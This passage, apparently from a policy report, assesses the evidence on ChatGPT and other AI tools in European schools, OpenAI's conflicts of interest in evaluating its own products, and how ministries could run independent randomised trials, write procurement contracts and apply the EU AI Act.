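Malta has nonetheless impressed some people in Estonia. In the opinion article *На месте Мальты должна была быть Эстония* ("Estonia should have been in Malta's place"), Demenkov (2026) argues that Estonia led the internet revolution three decades ago but now only watches while others carry out the AI revolution. That is harsh, since nearly all of Estonia's upper secondary schools have AI. Demenkov admires how Estonia made the internet an ordinary part of life in the 1990s, when the main obstacle was that people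 didn't have it. Most European teenagers already have AI, so reaching more people is less impressive now than it was then.

### Which country has evidence beyond adoption

Of these countries, Italy has the clearest result that goes beyond adoption, because the Bocconi researchers randomly assigned classes and had people mark the students' work. However, they measured what students produced with ChatGPT, not what they had learned, and the result comes from a university. Greece has reported how many people take part and that they like the tool, while Slovakia has reported how many licences it provides and that its pilot went well. OpenAI's report presents all four countries as good examples but contains no measured gains in student learning from any of them.

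Greece is in the best position to change this. Its rules apply to every public secondary school, but only 20 schools were in the ChatGPT Edu pilot. If the ministry invites more schools to apply and chooses among them by lottery, it can compare schools that have clear rules with schools that have rules, trained teachers and ChatGPT Edu. An exam without AI at the end of the year would show how much difference the training and ChatGPT Edu made. Slovakia could run a different experiment by giving some of its 80,000 teachers intensive training a year before the rest and testing their pupils. Because the government is giving accounts to teachers but not pupils, this would come close to measuring the effect of guidance alone.

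## Who should judge the results when the supplier also gives the advice

A lottery among Greek schools would settle little unless ministers and parents trusted whoever ran it. OpenAI is poorly placed to run one because it has a conflict of interest. It sells ChatGPT, advises governments on adopting it, works with researchers who study it, and publishes accounts of their findings. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has biased anything, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its interests influenced its judgment. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case for the same reason, even if she would have ruled fairly.

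### How bias could get in

OpenAI earns more when schools buy more accounts, so it has a reason to study how students should use ChatGPT rather than whether they should use it at all. Even an honest, well-run trial comparing ChatGPT with and without teacher training could fail to show that students would have done best with neither. OpenAI's commercial interest also affects what it sees as a problem. It has written of an "AI capability gap" among young American adults, a third of whom use ChatGPT regularly, though few use it to its full potential. A campaigner for a moratorium might worry more that a third already use it regularly.

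A supplier's advice can bias the evidence before results are measured, when a government chooses its goals. OpenAI offers ministries training and ChatGPT-based certificates. If a ministry made "AI skills" its national goal and measured progress by counting certificates, it could report success even if its students' unaided writing got worse.

Researchers who study ChatGPT often need OpenAI's data. Under an agreement that Stanford (2025) announced, OpenAI shares classroom data with the university's education researchers. The researchers planned to study whether some kinds of use improve learning and what makes usage rise or fall. Findings about usage would also be useful to a sales team. A researcher who hopes to get more data might describe a bad result gently, even if nobody asks her to.

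OpenAI can also influence how people understand a result by choosing the headline, even if it publishes every number.

Some of OpenAI's own language suggests that it wants research to help adoption along. In May it wrote that research partnerships should "build confidence in responsible adoption" and create the evidence for safe and effective use. But nobody knows whether confidence is justified until the evidence is in. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Learning & Cognitive Outcomes* placed the post in the "Go To Market" department, a business term for selling a product. The label appeared on an investor's job board and doesn't show who decides what the scientist may publish, but a ministry would be right to ask.

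### OpenAI's answer, and its study mode trial

OpenAI's main answer, in *Responsible AI in Education*, is that governments should judge results by learning, not usage, and commission studies a supplier can't veto. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, the report also covers feedback on Estonia's poorly rated student app. A company that wanted only flattering evidence would be very unlikely to give that advice or include that feedback.

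There are also good reasons to involve OpenAI in research, since it knows which version of ChatGPT students used and holds records of what they typed. Drug companies pay for trials of their own medicines too, but a regulator can demand the data and refuse approval. Schools have no equivalent regulator for chatbots.

OpenAI's trial of study mode shows how the company handles a mixed result. It randomly assigned more than 300 college students to prepare for exams with either one of two versions of study mode or ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students assigned to study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, they did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

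OpenAI published both exam results, along with the technical problems that cut into some students' study time. It also counted every student who was offered study mode, including those who barely used it. This is good practice, because dropping them would have left an unusually keen group to compare with everyone else. But the opening of the same post mentions only "promising gains in student performance", and a busy minister could easily miss that one of the two exams showed no clear gain.

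Marc Watkins attended OpenAI's education summit in March 2026 with more than 100 university leaders. In *OpenAI's Education Pitch Has a Free Version Problem*, he described an "intense focus on adoption" but added that OpenAI's staff also talked about the learning students might lose through overuse.

### The OpenAI Learning Lab

The OpenAI Learning Lab brings together several of the groups that study ChatGPT in education. Its founding members include researchers from Arizona State University, the UCL Knowledge Lab and the MIT Media Lab. The University of Tartu and Stanford are developing its measures with OpenAI. At its first meeting, held at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, Tartu researchers presented their study of how AI affects thinking over time, and the group discussed the Bocconi trial. Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes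 the network as a response to education systems moving from pilots to wider deployment.

One of the Lab's stated goals is to share findings that "inform the product". That could make ChatGPT better for students, but product research is not independent evaluation. OpenAI also asked for "rapid proof points" alongside longer studies that can establish cause. In business, a proof point is evidence that supports a claim the company already makes, so it's not obvious from the phrase that OpenAI wants studies that might find harm.

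In its newsletter and March post, OpenAI doesn't give the Lab's budget, say who controls the data, or promise that members can publish without its approval. It points researchers to a programme of free credits for its models, and says it is "supporting" studies at several universities. Universities usually insist on the right to publish, so the members may well have it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the agreements.

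The Lab's main tool is the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which OpenAI plans to release to schools and governments. Software picks out "learning moments" in students' conversations with ChatGPT and scores them on whether the student achieved her aim and whether the chatbot followed good teaching principles. Other parts of the suite track students over time and give them standard tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking through ChatGPT.

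The suite could help explain why a tool works, since exam marks alone don't show whether a student gave up after one hint or kept trying. It is less suited to deciding whether schools should use ChatGPT at all, because a student who learns from a textbook has no conversations to score. It also tracks "productive engagement", which depends partly on how often students interact with the chatbot. That is close to the usage figures that OpenAI tells governments to discount.

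OpenAI also intends to use the results to improve its models. If it adjusts ChatGPT to get high scores from the grading software, those scores could rise without students learning more, much as a school can raise its marks by drilling pupils on past papers. An outside evaluator could guard against this with a final exam that OpenAI's developers haven't seen. The suite can include schools' exam results where available, and these should take priority in a trial of whether students learn.

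### What other suppliers offer

Like OpenAI, other suppliers lack proof that their AI products help students learn. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), from an American nonprofit that reviews school curriculum materials, examined what ten suppliers had made public about their AI products. Only one cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected student outcomes. Some of the others displayed older research on the original product beside its new AI features, which could lead buyers to think both had been tested.

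Ten suppliers are too few to estimate a share for the whole market. Even if EdReports had picked them at random, a result of one in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. EdReports instead chose them to cover different kinds of company. It looked only at public material, so some suppliers may have had unpublished studies, but a school can't use those to compare products.

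EdReports also found that the field had made more progress in judging risks than teaching quality. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, then paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on the risks of AI. That is understandable for a child safety group, but it leaves schools with less help in judging whether a product teaches anything. Bellwether (2025), an American education consultancy, found that people mostly measure AI tools by hours saved, logins and features used.

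Microsoft's pledges for schools also deal mainly with risk. It agreed to the teachers' union's contract terms about a week after New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums, and in December it published a plain-language guide for parents. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees its work with schools, told Keierleber that "casual" use without a teacher's oversight can hold students back, and described the terms as a way to raise standards until lawmakers act. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, said the standards were far from the industry's first such effort. The terms are still a useful precedent, because a school could also use a contract to ask a supplier to cooperate with evaluations.

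### How to run a fair test

The evidence base is small. A Stanford review found only 20 strong studies of cause and effect published by September 2025, with mixed results for students, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues. A ministry that wants to add a good one could proceed like this:

1. **Choose the main outcome in advance.** The ministry could register "marks in a maths test next September" before the trial starts.
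2. **Create a comparison group by lottery.** Schools that volunteer to go first often have more enthusiastic heads, and their students might have improved anyway.
3. **Test students without AI, once straight afterwards and again months later.** The second test shows how much they remember.
4. **Give an outside evaluator control of the data.** OpenAI can supply usage records, but it shouldn't hold the test scores or decide which students to leave out.
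5. **Publish by a fixed date, whatever the result.** A disappointing study that stays in a drawer makes the published ones look better than they should.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, is about to do much of this. Its three randomised trials, planned for spring and summer 2027, will use evaluators from outside the AI companies.

| Evaluator | Subject and age | Comparison | Test |
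| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verian | Maths, Year 9 (ages 13–14) | Google Gemini's guided mode or usual homework support, for six weeks | In class |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Science, Year 10 (ages 14–15) | Guided AI, standard AI or revision without AI | Without AI, one to two weeks later |
| University of Leeds and partners | Biology, Year 9 | Learning with or without AI | Repeated about three weeks later |

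The science trial is especially useful because it includes both standard AI and no AI, so it can show whether guidance produces a gain or only reduces a loss. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, that trial will use Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. Its guidance comes from the software, though, not from a teacher. In the Leeds trial, three weeks is a short period for testing how much biology pupils forget.

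### An illustrative rollout in stages

Few ministries can buy accounts and train teachers everywhere at once, so most programmes will reach some schools before others. If a lottery decides which schools go first, the schools still waiting can serve as a comparison group at little extra cost.

Suppose a country has 120 schools (all numbers here are invented). A lottery gives 60 of them ChatGPT and teacher training this September, and the other 60 wait a year. An outside evaluator tests 50 students at each school, who work without AI, next June and again in September before the waiting schools start.

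| Illustrative average mark out of 100 | First 60 schools | Waiting schools | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homework, with AI allowed | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| June test without AI | 56 | 52 | 4 |
| September test without AI | 49 | 48 | 1 |

If individual marks have a standard deviation of 20 and students in the same school are moderately alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.15), the 3,000 students in each group provide about as much information as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.15), or about 360, independent students. The margin of error on the difference between the groups on each test is then 1.96 × 20 × √(2/360), or about 3 marks. The June gain is probably real, and between 1 and 7 marks. The September result could reflect anything from a loss of 2 marks to a gain of 4.

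A supplier could advertise the nine-mark improvement in homework, and a minister could quote the four marks from June. But if the ministry had registered the September test as its main outcome, it would have to report no clear lasting gain. That would be a reason to improve the programme before paying for it in every school, though it wouldn't prove that the programme had failed.

Comparing the first 60 schools with the waiting schools also prevents the common mistake of crediting the programme with the whole gain. If both groups had averaged 50 the previous June, the first 60 schools would have gained 6 marks. The waiting schools would have gained 2 without the programme, so only 4 of the 6 marks could be due to it.

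The ministry could learn more by dividing the schools into three groups of 40. One would get teacher training and ChatGPT, another only the training, and the third would wait for both. This would show how much ChatGPT adds to training, but the margin of error would be larger, about 3.6 marks instead of 3.

### Who could run it

A ministry isn't a neutral judge either, because a minister who has announced a national programme and spent millions on it has almost as much reason as the supplier to want good results. University researchers can have a stake too. In Estonia, University of Tartu researchers helped develop the student app, and the university is also running the trial. The developers and evaluators may be different people, but other countries should keep development and evaluation separate where they can.

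The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sees a case for an expert organisation that evaluates and audits AI used in schools and advises schools on general-purpose tools. It found that schools without such help rely too much on marketing. Brookings has proposed a permanent network of volunteer school districts where researchers could run quick randomised trials of new tools every term. This would make each trial cheaper, because researchers wouldn't have to recruit schools from scratch. But one-term trials would miss much of what students later forget, and districts that volunteer may be better organised than the rest.

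Both would need steady funding from someone other than the companies under review. A commissioned review can still be frank, as the Tartu ethicists' risk assessment for AI Leap was, but frankness is easier when the reviewer doesn't depend on the same client for future work.

### What governments can put in contracts

A government has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that American states and the federal education department can already use their purchasing and oversight powers to deal with poorly tested AI. A national ministry buying 80,000 accounts can probably negotiate better terms than a district buying 800.

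The contract should fix the renewal price, or at least cap its increase, and list which AI features cost extra. EdReports found that suppliers often don't make this clear. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teachers is free for verified American school teachers until June 2027, according to Nemko Digital, a firm that advises companies on AI regulation. By then, some teachers will have built a year's lessons around it, so schools should find out the later price before teachers start using it.

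Education Week reports that Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to find out who controls the data they enter, check whether the supplier shares it, and collect only what they need. A contract can make these points binding and set a deadline for the supplier to delete students' conversations.

Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy. Paying in stages, as the product is shown to work, would limit such a loss. Schools also need to be able to export their lesson materials in a format that other software can open, or they will have to start again when they switch suppliers.

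The supplier should agree to give usage records to an evaluator the government chooses, and give up any right to block or delay publication. OpenAI has itself recommended a clause against such vetoes, so it would find it awkward to refuse one. The supplier should also tell the evaluator when it changes the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that general-purpose AI keeps evolving, which complicates long studies, and an unannounced update in February could leave researchers unsure what they had tested. The government should be able to end the contract without penalty if the trial finds harm.

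### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. In education, these include deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, document how the systems work, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Schools must follow the supplier's instructions and have competent people oversee the system.

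An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the education uses above and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Schools therefore won't have the full protection of the high-risk rules during the 2026–27 school year. The Act's ban on AI that infers students' emotions, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, already applies, as does EU privacy law.

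The high-risk label depends on what a system is for. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis probably isn't high-risk. One that marks a student's answers and uses the marks to decide what she studies next could be, because the Act covers evaluations that steer learning. A school can also change a general chatbot's legal position by using it to grade exams.

Even when the duties apply, they will mainly protect students' safety and rights. The AI Act doesn't require a trial to see whether students learn more, so a government that wants one has to put it in the contract.
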